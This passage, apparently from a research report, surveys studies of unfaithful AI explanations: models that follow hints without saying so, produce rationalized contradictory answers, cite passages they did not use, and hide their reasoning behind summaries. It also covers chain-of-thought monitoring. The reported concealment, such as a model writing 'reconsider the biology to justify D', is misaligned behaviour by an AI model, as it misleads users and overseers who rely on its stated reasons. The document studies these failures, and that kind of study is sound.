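Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the rate of mention to 100% in the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, models still appeared to report one in 68.2% of trials. That would be similar to the mistake of the readers who credited the messy crib with an effect it didn't have. However, some of these reports may have been misclassified, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would have counted "I see no hints here" as reporting one. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the software's classifications by hand.

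### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

A chain of thought can be a rationalization even though it comes before the answer, because the model's answer can be fixed before it writes the argument. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the text off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it. The paper warns that this doesn't settle whether the text is faithful, since reasoning written after a conclusion may still correctly describe how the model reached it.

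Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without putting hints or biases in the prompts. They asked questions in pairs, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example of that wrong answer, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

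Each of these arguments looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" for this type of question and found an argument to match. In other pairs, the models changed the facts instead, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and erred in that direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for written reasoning. A much larger allowance made Claude slightly worse. It invented grounds for answering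 some questions that it had declined to answer, for lack of information, when it had less room to reason.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks nearly perfect on the paired questions, although it mentioned only about a quarter of the hints in Chen's experiment. The two figures are compatible because the paired questions measure how often strong contradictions occur among all pairs, while the hint method looks only at cases where a known cause changed the answer. A user who wants to know how often explanations go wrong in everyday use would need a rate closer to the first, but the second is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular influence, such as a customer's postcode.

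Some contradictions may arise because the order of the words affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then bases its answer on those facts, as its explanation says. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain every contradiction, because they could partly detect the leaning in the model's internal numbers before it began to reason, though they call this evidence preliminary. Some of the flagged pairs are also probably noise. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

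### Tracing a sum

All these experiments infer the cause from changes in the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for examining the computation itself by identifying meaningful patterns in a model's activations and following how they affect one another.

This is how they found the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 one way and described another. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly. The schoolbook method it described is also correct and would help a pupil learn addition, even though the model didn't get its answer that way.

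Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of human reports, because the model's description is what an observer would have guessed from the question and answer alone.

The tracing also showed Claude rationalizing an answer. The researchers gave it a hard trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Barez and colleagues explain that the model started from the 4, worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it, and then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched the written steps. The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another.

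These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to interpret the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The finding about addition is fairly secure because the researchers found a mechanism that performs the addition. Showing that a calculation never happened is harder, because it could have taken place in the part of the computation that the method misses.

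### Clues that a model has to work out

A model can easily use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organization METR tested whether models also leave out hints that are harder to use. Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

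Some of METR's 131 clues revealed the answer immediately, while others required a calculation or the solution to a riddle. METR measured how well each model could solve the clues without writing anything. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three where the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had used a clue, based on the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue itself. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue, and about 99% even for the simplest clues. When the model had solved the problem honestly, o3 judged so correctly in 96.2% of cases. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a clue can still show that the model used one, for instance because the answer to a very hard problem appears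 without a derivation.

This is strong evidence that a chain of thought contains useful information, but it doesn't make the text a reliable explanation for a user. METR's standard is deliberately relaxed. In its hypothetical example, a model works through the calculation in the clue but says it saw the numbers in a dream, and METR counts this as faithful because the steps are there. That standard is reasonable for monitoring a model for misconduct, but a user who reads the text to learn the model's reasons would get a false one.

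The detector was also given a specific question, whereas a user seldom knows which hidden influence to look for. When the influence is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 100 out of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, a detector with METR's accuracy would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

The models in METR's study often ignored the clues, so the researchers wrote a prompt to make the models use them reliably. The researchers describe this prompt as rather unnatural and note that it may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

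Newer models show the same difference between simple and complex hints. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) took an experiment done on Google's Gemini models and repeated it on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 60 questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, and a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

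With simple hints, every model followed the hint without saying so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points for the open models gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points. Some chains of thought explicitly showed what the model was doing. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer was A, and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

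Dhoot and Hao caution that the low figure for complex hints may mean either that the models couldn't use these hints silently or that they were less inclined to follow them. They also found that how often a model follows hints is a poor predictor of how often it conceals them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but followed hints only moderately often. A developer therefore can't assume that results for one model will hold for the next one it puts in its product.

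The distinction between simple and complex hints is reassuring for people who worry about a model planning elaborate sabotage, since such a plan would probably need written reasoning. It is much less reassuring about the influences that matter to a customer, such as a postcode, a job title or an opinion the user mentioned in passing, because these can affect the model's answer without any written reasoning.

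### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint method itself. A language model's computation is spread over many numbers, and any readable account of it has to leave things out. In their view, a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, so the omission alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

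They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. They then tested the failures in other ways, including by replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases the model was using the text, even though the text didn't mention the hint. They also found that the hint affected the answer partly by changing what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

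This is good evidence that chains of thought affect models' answers. But a text can affect an answer and still misstate why the model gave it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write down three arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to answer C, a reader who sees only the arguments will think that the evidence favoured C from the start. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought needn't describe every internal step, but they require it to include all the causally important factors. That is the better standard for explaining an answer to a user, and it requires the chain of thought to mention a hint that changed the answer, since few causes could be more important.

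Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some attempts when asked repeatedly. With the Stanford professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, and a product normally shows the user one explanation.

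The comparison between hints is more informative. When the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a black square beside the suggested option, the model almost never mentioned it, however many attempts it made. Selectivity may explain some of the failures to mention professors, but it is a less convincing explanation when a cause is almost never mentioned.

### What a product can build from this text

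Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's question, but in a product, much of what influences a model comes from elsewhere, such as a search, a customer database or a stored profile. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. They asked 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) for a view on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information that revealed the user's leanings. The information was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or a software tool returned it.

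The answers matched the user's leanings about half the time in every condition. When the information came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to state in their chain of thought that they were tailoring the answer. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they got a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them more likely to say so.

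Since each question had two sides, some answers would have matched the user's view by chance, leaving nothing to disclose. Such matches are unlikely to explain differences as large as OLMo's, because the models followed the user's leanings at similar rates in both conditions. The result is especially worrying for products, because an assistant that reads a customer's emails before making a recommendation combines both conditions in which the models disclosed least.

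Many developers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as a record of the model's reasons. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and in 217 of them the main method or a safety argument depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 14 out of 35.

When a product bases its explanation of an answer on the chain of thought, the explanation omits whatever the chain of thought omits. If the chain of thought never mentions the customer's browsing history, a summary of it won't either, and shortening the text can only remove more. A second model that gets only the question and the answer has even less information. It is like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who hadn't read the applicant's file and gave the reasons anyone would expect. The paragraph about Ms Hale's missing receipts gives this kind of reason, since a stranger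 could have come up with it after a minute with her claim form.

A developer could apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard with the prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Two groups would predict the tool's decisions on altered claims after seeing the original claim forms and decisions, but only one group would also read the explanations. If that group predicts no better than the other, the explanations give customers no information about the tool that they couldn't have guessed.

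## Experiments on whether a cited source was used

A citation is easier to test than a paragraph of reasons because it names one document, and an experimenter can edit that document or a competing one and run the model again. These experiments show that models often choose citations by matching words, but it is harder to show where the answers came from.

### The planting probe

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan gave five passages to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion weights, and asked it who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

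Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported the answer.

The probe always has these three steps:

1. The model answers a question from a set of passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement into a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
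3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

A few stray words don't make a passage a source for the answer, so a faithful citation should stay where it was.

### The 57% figure

The probe comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the 2024 preprint. They tested Command R+, Cohere's model with 104 billion weights, on 1,444 questions that people had really asked and that Wikipedia can answer. The model received five documents for each question. The experimenters planted words in three kinds of document:

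| Document with the planted words | Cases | Original statement reappeared | Model cited the altered document | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates exclude cases where the model's second answer no longer contained the original statement, since there was then no matching citation to compare. If those cases counted as failures to attract a citation, the 57% would fall to 39%. Khan and Bhuyan object to excluding them because a statement's reappearance doesn't show that the planted words had any effect. In their own experiment, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted.

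Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement. In a published example, it correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. After the experimenters added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage along with the original two. The 57% therefore includes cases where the model cited the decoy in addition to its original sources, as well as cases where the decoy replaced one. It measures how often the model cited a decoy, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

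Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to produce the answer. When the model had cited an altered document, they gave it only that document. It reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it was given documents it had originally cited. So most of the altered documents were not real sources of the statement. But even 30% to 40% is surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers vary a good deal whenever its documents change.

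### A control run without the planted words

A raw rate can mislead if the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which they ran the model on the same passages without the planted words. They call the difference the attributable rate:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

On Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues had used, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 statements, compared with 0 of 371 in the control run. The difference, 14.0%, is the attributable rate.

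| Dataset | Cited with words planted | Cited in control | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as about one citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia articles. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia. RAGTruth has passages from the wider web and longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these differences lowered the rate. All four rates are far below 57%, perhaps partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the decoy had to replace the original citation rather than be added to it.

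The zeros in the control column follow from the design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the experimenters had the model always choose the most likely next word, so it repeated its original answer. They had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it. The control rules out a background rate of citation, but it can't show that the meaning or wording of the four words mattered. To test this, they would have needed to add four unrelated words to the same passage. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so the model may have responded partly to their position.

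The control matters much more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted how often the model cited such a passage anywhere in its new answer. On Natural Questions it did so in 58 of 69 cases (84.1%), and the rates across the four datasets ranged from 79% to 90%. But the control rate is 100%, because the experimenters chose only passages that the original answer cited. The attributable rate on Natural Questions is therefore 84.1% − 100%, or −15.9 percentage points, which means that planting the words made the model slightly less likely to cite the passage anywhere in its answer.

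When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the rates were 11% to 20%, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues had also matched citations to statements, so the 100% result in the control doesn't refute their 55% figure.

### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers now train some search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's final answer against a reference and rewards the model when they match. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the researchers could compare each agent with that model.

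The training didn't measurably improve the citations. On Natural Questions, the agents' attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. Across all four datasets, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a clear difference, and it was for the worse, with R-Search at 5.9% on RAGTruth against the original model's 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the lack of improvement to the reward. It depends on the answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but not on whether the citation is right, so an agent can get full credit for a correct answer while citing the wrong passage.

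The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, a change that large would have cut the rate in half, so an improvement from 14% to 11% could easily have gone unnoticed. The agents' developers had also trained them to search repeatedly, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages so that every model would have the same evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that can choose its own sources might cite them differently.

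### What a moved citation proves

The Heath Ledger result has at least two explanations. The model may have drawn the answer from its training, or it may have taken it from passage 1. In either case, it could then have chosen its citation by matching words. The citation could move under both explanations, so the probe shows that citations follow surface wording but doesn't show that the original answer came from training.

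Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a third reading, that the model may have cited passage 4 in an attempt to obey the prompt. The prompt told it to use only the passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain words from the answer. This reading is believable for a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", but much less so for the one about Nixon's speech. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each reading applied.

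A citation that doesn't switch to the decoy is also weak evidence of how the model got its answer. In 319 of the 371 cases on Natural Questions, the model didn't cite the decoy, but it could have answered from memory and cited the article that fitted best. The 14% of cases in which it did cite the decoy is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of answers that came from memory.

Changing the facts in the passages, as in the Berlin and Bonn example, is a more direct way to learn where an answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* with six models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

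When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model correctly dated the film to 1977 but cited three of the altered passages, which dated it to 1952. In another case, the model followed the altered passages and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was wrong.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory by this measure, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Khan and Bhuyan also used, gave 35 of its 426 answers (8.2%) from memory. The four models with at least three billion weights attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers. A reader therefore can't take a citation as a sign that the model used the passages.

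How often a model keeps its original answer depends heavily on how far the replacement is from the original fact. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by two to five years, the 7B model kept its answer in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. They accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. Small oversights also affect the rate. They initially left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" while the text below gave a different year. Correcting this reduced the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

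Another of their results makes a moved citation weaker evidence that the model answered from memory. In 220 cases, the 7B model could give the original number without any passages, so it evidently knew these facts. When given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. A model may therefore know who played the Joker and still take the answer from the passage.

Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that judge whether a passage supports a statement. These did no better than chance at detecting whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to the nature of the problem, since a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, but the passages in this experiment contradicted the answers from memory, so a competent program should have caught many of them. The result is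 better evidence that the programs were weak than that the problem itself was to blame.

Another way to test whether a source was used is to remove documents one at a time and see how the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) does this for a 3B model's answer to whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one cited document had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably. However, the method counts a change of wording as influence even if the meaning stays the same. It also sets the threshold for "influential" separately for each question, so that about half of the documents normally pass. This single example shows that uncited documents can affect an answer's wording, but not that the model took its facts from them.

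### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it does or doesn't add a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, along with a document and an instruction to cite the document only if it was relevant. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated statement of the same form.

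The researchers then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. If copying the numbers from one part of the network makes the bracket more likely, that part contributes to citing.

Many parts of the network contributed, and no single part could reliably produce a citation on its own, but disrupting one important part could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite. An early step matched the name in the document with the name in the question. The word "Uganda" in the question was identical in both runs, yet copying the model's internal numbers at that word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort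 and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

They changed the strength of these parts and confirmed that the parts affect citation. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening a stricter selection of parts removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so these parts are far from enough for accurate citation.

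This is good evidence that matching names helps to trigger citations in this model. The case for two separate processes is weaker, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. The choice of documents may also have favoured the result. An unrelated document about another country contains a different name from the relevant one, so comparing them will tend to pick out the parts of the model that match names. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention the capital would have been a harder test of whether the model checks that a document contains the answer.

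Signs of stored knowledge can also accompany good citations. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared supported and unsupported citations in Llama models with three and eight billion weights. Supported citations came with stronger activity in the parts of the network that researchers associate with knowledge from training. The model may use this knowledge to confirm what it reads. The two models differed in how these parts worked with the parts that read the documents, so findings about a model with eight billion weights may not carry over to a much larger one.

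### Citations written with the answer or added later

A product can have the model write citations as it answers, or add them to a finished text. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using four datasets and mostly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recommend adding citations later for most high-stakes uses. On the ALCE dataset, the most advanced method they tested for adding citations later scored 42% for correctness and 75% for coverage, while the most advanced method for writing citations with the answer scored 21% and 37%.

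These advanced methods differ in more than timing, however. One searches for evidence repeatedly and checks it, while the other has the model reason step by step. The paper's results for plain retrieval make a fairer comparison:

| Dataset | Correctness: with the answer | Correctness: added later | Coverage: with the answer | Coverage: added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
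| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Correctness combines the share of produced citations that were right with the share of right citations that the method found. Coverage is the share of right citations that appear in the response. Adding citations after the answer was written gave higher coverage on all four datasets, but writing them with the answer gave higher correctness on three. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage in nearly the same words as the second part of correctness but reports much higher values for coverage.

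Saxena and colleagues also had two library staff rate 100 responses for each method and dataset. Every claim had proper support in 78% of the responses with citations added later and in 69% of the others. The raters found citations that were invented or came from outside the permitted sources in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second.

Whether it is better to add citations later seems to depend on how well the model can cite by itself. *AGRaME* (2024) reports that adding citations later clearly improved the output of models with four and seven billion weights. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), researchers replaced the models' citations with citations to the most similar passages. This helped only models that cited poorly. For models that cited well, the new citations supported the statements less well and included more irrelevant sources. Saxena's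 results for a model with eight billion weights are therefore a poor guide for products with much stronger models.

None of these comparisons measured whether the model used the cited document, which a later search can identify only by coincidence.

### Larger and newer models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest is Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues were testing in 2024. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models in these studies also date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion weights. None of the published results covered here applies the planting probe or the false-number test to a current leading model.

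Abbas and colleagues' results give some reason to expect larger models to answer from memory more often. Within the Qwen family, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, presumably because larger models know more. But Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, more than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so size isn't the only factor.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number from the passages, gave the number it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the largest model gave the planted year of 2029 but warned that this might be an error. Disclosing the conflict is more honest than silently choosing one number, but it also means that a strong model may notice the manipulation and behave differently than it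 would with ordinary documents.

Newer models are much better at the simpler task of citing sources that exist. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on questions about Thai law and had them cite sections of statutes from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Because the models had no documents to read, the result also shows that a real citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

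*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages. But factual accuracy, meaning whether the source supported the statement, was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. It fell further when the models searched more, although the links looked as good as before.

Nothing technical prevents outsiders from also testing whether the leading models use the sources they cite. To plant words or change a number, the tester only needs to control the documents and be able to ask the question again. A hosted model's answers may vary between identical requests, so the tester would have to measure the control rate, which would no longer be zero by design.

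## Explanations written by a second model

An explanation written by a second model is harder to test than a citation, because outsiders often don't know what that model received. In some products, the second model reads the first model's chain of thought and shortens it. In others, it receives only the question and the answer, and comes up with its own reasons.

### What providers show in place of the reasoning

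As of November 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes the reasoning text that developers receive as a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. No setting returns the original reasoning. On 14 of the 19 models in the guide, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get no reasoning text unless they request it, although they pay for all the reasoning either way.

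Several recent Claude models can write progress updates for the user during a long task, saying what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic summarizes even these updates before developers receive them. If a developer has also asked for summaries of the model's reasoning, both arrive in the same format with nothing to tell them apart. A product could therefore display a summary of an update written for the user under the heading "Reasoning".

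OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) similarly advises developers who run its open-weight gpt-oss models not to show users the raw chain of thought, because it may contain harmful material or reveal information the developer wants to keep private, such as instructions to the model. It recommends showing users a summary instead, as in ChatGPT, where the summarizer also blocks harmful content.

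Google describes its summaries of Gemini's reasoning differently from page to page. In *Gemini thinking*, it says the summaries, which developers have to switch on, "provide insights into the model's internal reasoning process". In a guide to Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, Google calls them "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". But in *Thinking*, a guide for business customers, it says a panel shows "the full thinking process", and then says the same panel shows a summarized one. The guide's sample summary, for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, includes the sentence "My gut tells me to try factoring", which a reader could easily mistake for part of a transcript.

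### Why providers summarize

Some raw chains of thought used to be public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said a smaller model summarized only the longer ones, around 5% of the total. OpenAI hid the raw text of its reasoning models from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour.

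OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating users. If it trained the model to write acceptable reasoning, the model might learn to do so whatever it was actually doing. So OpenAI didn't train the chain of thought this way, which meant that it could contain things the company didn't want users to see. With a summarizer, the company can keep the original as evidence and show users a presentable version.

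Willison, who builds software with these models, takes "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training models on the reasoning, and calls the decision a big step backwards for developers who need to know how a model handled a complex prompt. Google heard similar complaints when it replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse".

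These are reasonable grounds for hiding the original, but only one of them, user experience, is about helping the reader, and none requires the summary to be accurate. Kilpatrick's remark is true of the model's performance, which doesn't depend on what Google displays. But the change removed evidence that developers could use to find out why a prompt failed.

### A locked audit trail

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a log of each session on the user's computer. In mid-2026, one user opened these logs to read the agent's reasoning and found a string of 600 unreadable characters instead. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna explains that the string is the reasoning in encrypted form, that Anthropic keeps the key, and that the screen shows only a summary of the reasoning. McCanna warns readers to consider this before they "promise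 anyone an audit trail".

The complaint is justified because a company that lets an agent change its software may later have to explain why the agent deleted something, and another model's summary is weak evidence of the reason. McCanna compares the summary to a photograph saved as a JPEG, which loses detail. The comparison understates the problem, since a summarizer can also add things that weren't in the original.

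McCanna goes too far, however, in treating the hidden text as the thinking that actually drove the agent. In the hint experiments, models often left decisive influences out of the chain of thought itself. The raw text would be a better record than the summary, but still incomplete. Logs of what the agent received and did are more dependable, and McCanna notes that users can still collect these with some effort. Anthropic's servers also decrypt the hidden reasoning whenever the user continues the conversation, so an investigator who could compel Anthropic's help might be able to read it.

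### What can go wrong at each step

Suppose that an online shop's assistant recommends a laptop. In its chain of thought, the model first picks laptop A for its battery life, then notices that it misread the specifications. It considers the shop's instruction to favour its own brand and settles on laptop C, the second lightest on the list. The customer's history of expensive purchases also pushed the model towards a more expensive laptop, but the chain of thought doesn't mention that. The customer reads, "I compared battery life, weight and price, and chose C as the lightest."

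| Step | What happens to the laptop explanation | What the customer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its chain of thought | It leaves out the purchase history | Past spending affected the choice |
| A filter removes sensitive text | It cuts the shop's instruction | The shop wanted to sell its own brand |
| The summarizer shortens the rest | It drops the misread battery figure | The model got a specification wrong and changed its mind |
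| The summarizer makes a mistake | It turns "second lightest" into "lightest" | Another laptop weighs less |

The filter is most harmful here because it removes the main reason for the recommendation. OpenAI suggests keeping developers' instructions from users. A shop may have good grounds to keep its instructions private, but if they decided the outcome, an explanation that omits them will be unfaithful by design. Anthropic's system can also withhold parts of the reasoning on safety grounds, and the developer then receives a block with no readable text. This misleads users less than a smooth paragraph would, provided that the product tells them something is missing.

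Summaries can easily leave out abandoned attempts because they look unimportant. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an idea that the model rejected may not seem key. These passages can be the most revealing. If a summarizer left out Claude Opus 4.8's remark about reconsidering the biology "to justify D", readers would lose the sign that the model reached its conclusion before its argument.

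A summary can also be more useful than the original chain of thought, which may run to many pages. A customer who reads none of them learns nothing about the cause of the answer, and would be much better served by a two-sentence summary that named the shop's instruction, provided it was accurate.

### Tests of summaries measure safety

OpenAI has published several tests of its summarizers. For the *o1 system card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests, researchers gave o1-preview prompts designed to elicit forbidden content and found that in 0.06% of responses, the summary contained such content but the answer didn't. They also checked whether summaries improperly repeated training data and found no instances. The summarizer for two later models, o3 and o4-mini, scored 0.95 on a measure of how often its output complied with OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI's *deep research system card*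 describes similar safety tests of the specially prompted o3-mini that summarizes the reasoning of ChatGPT's research agent.

None of these tests checks a summary's accuracy against the chain of thought. A summarizer that always wrote "I considered the question carefully" would pass all of them. Anthropic and Google don't give an accuracy figure in their guides either. Users therefore have no published error rate for the reasoning summaries in these products.

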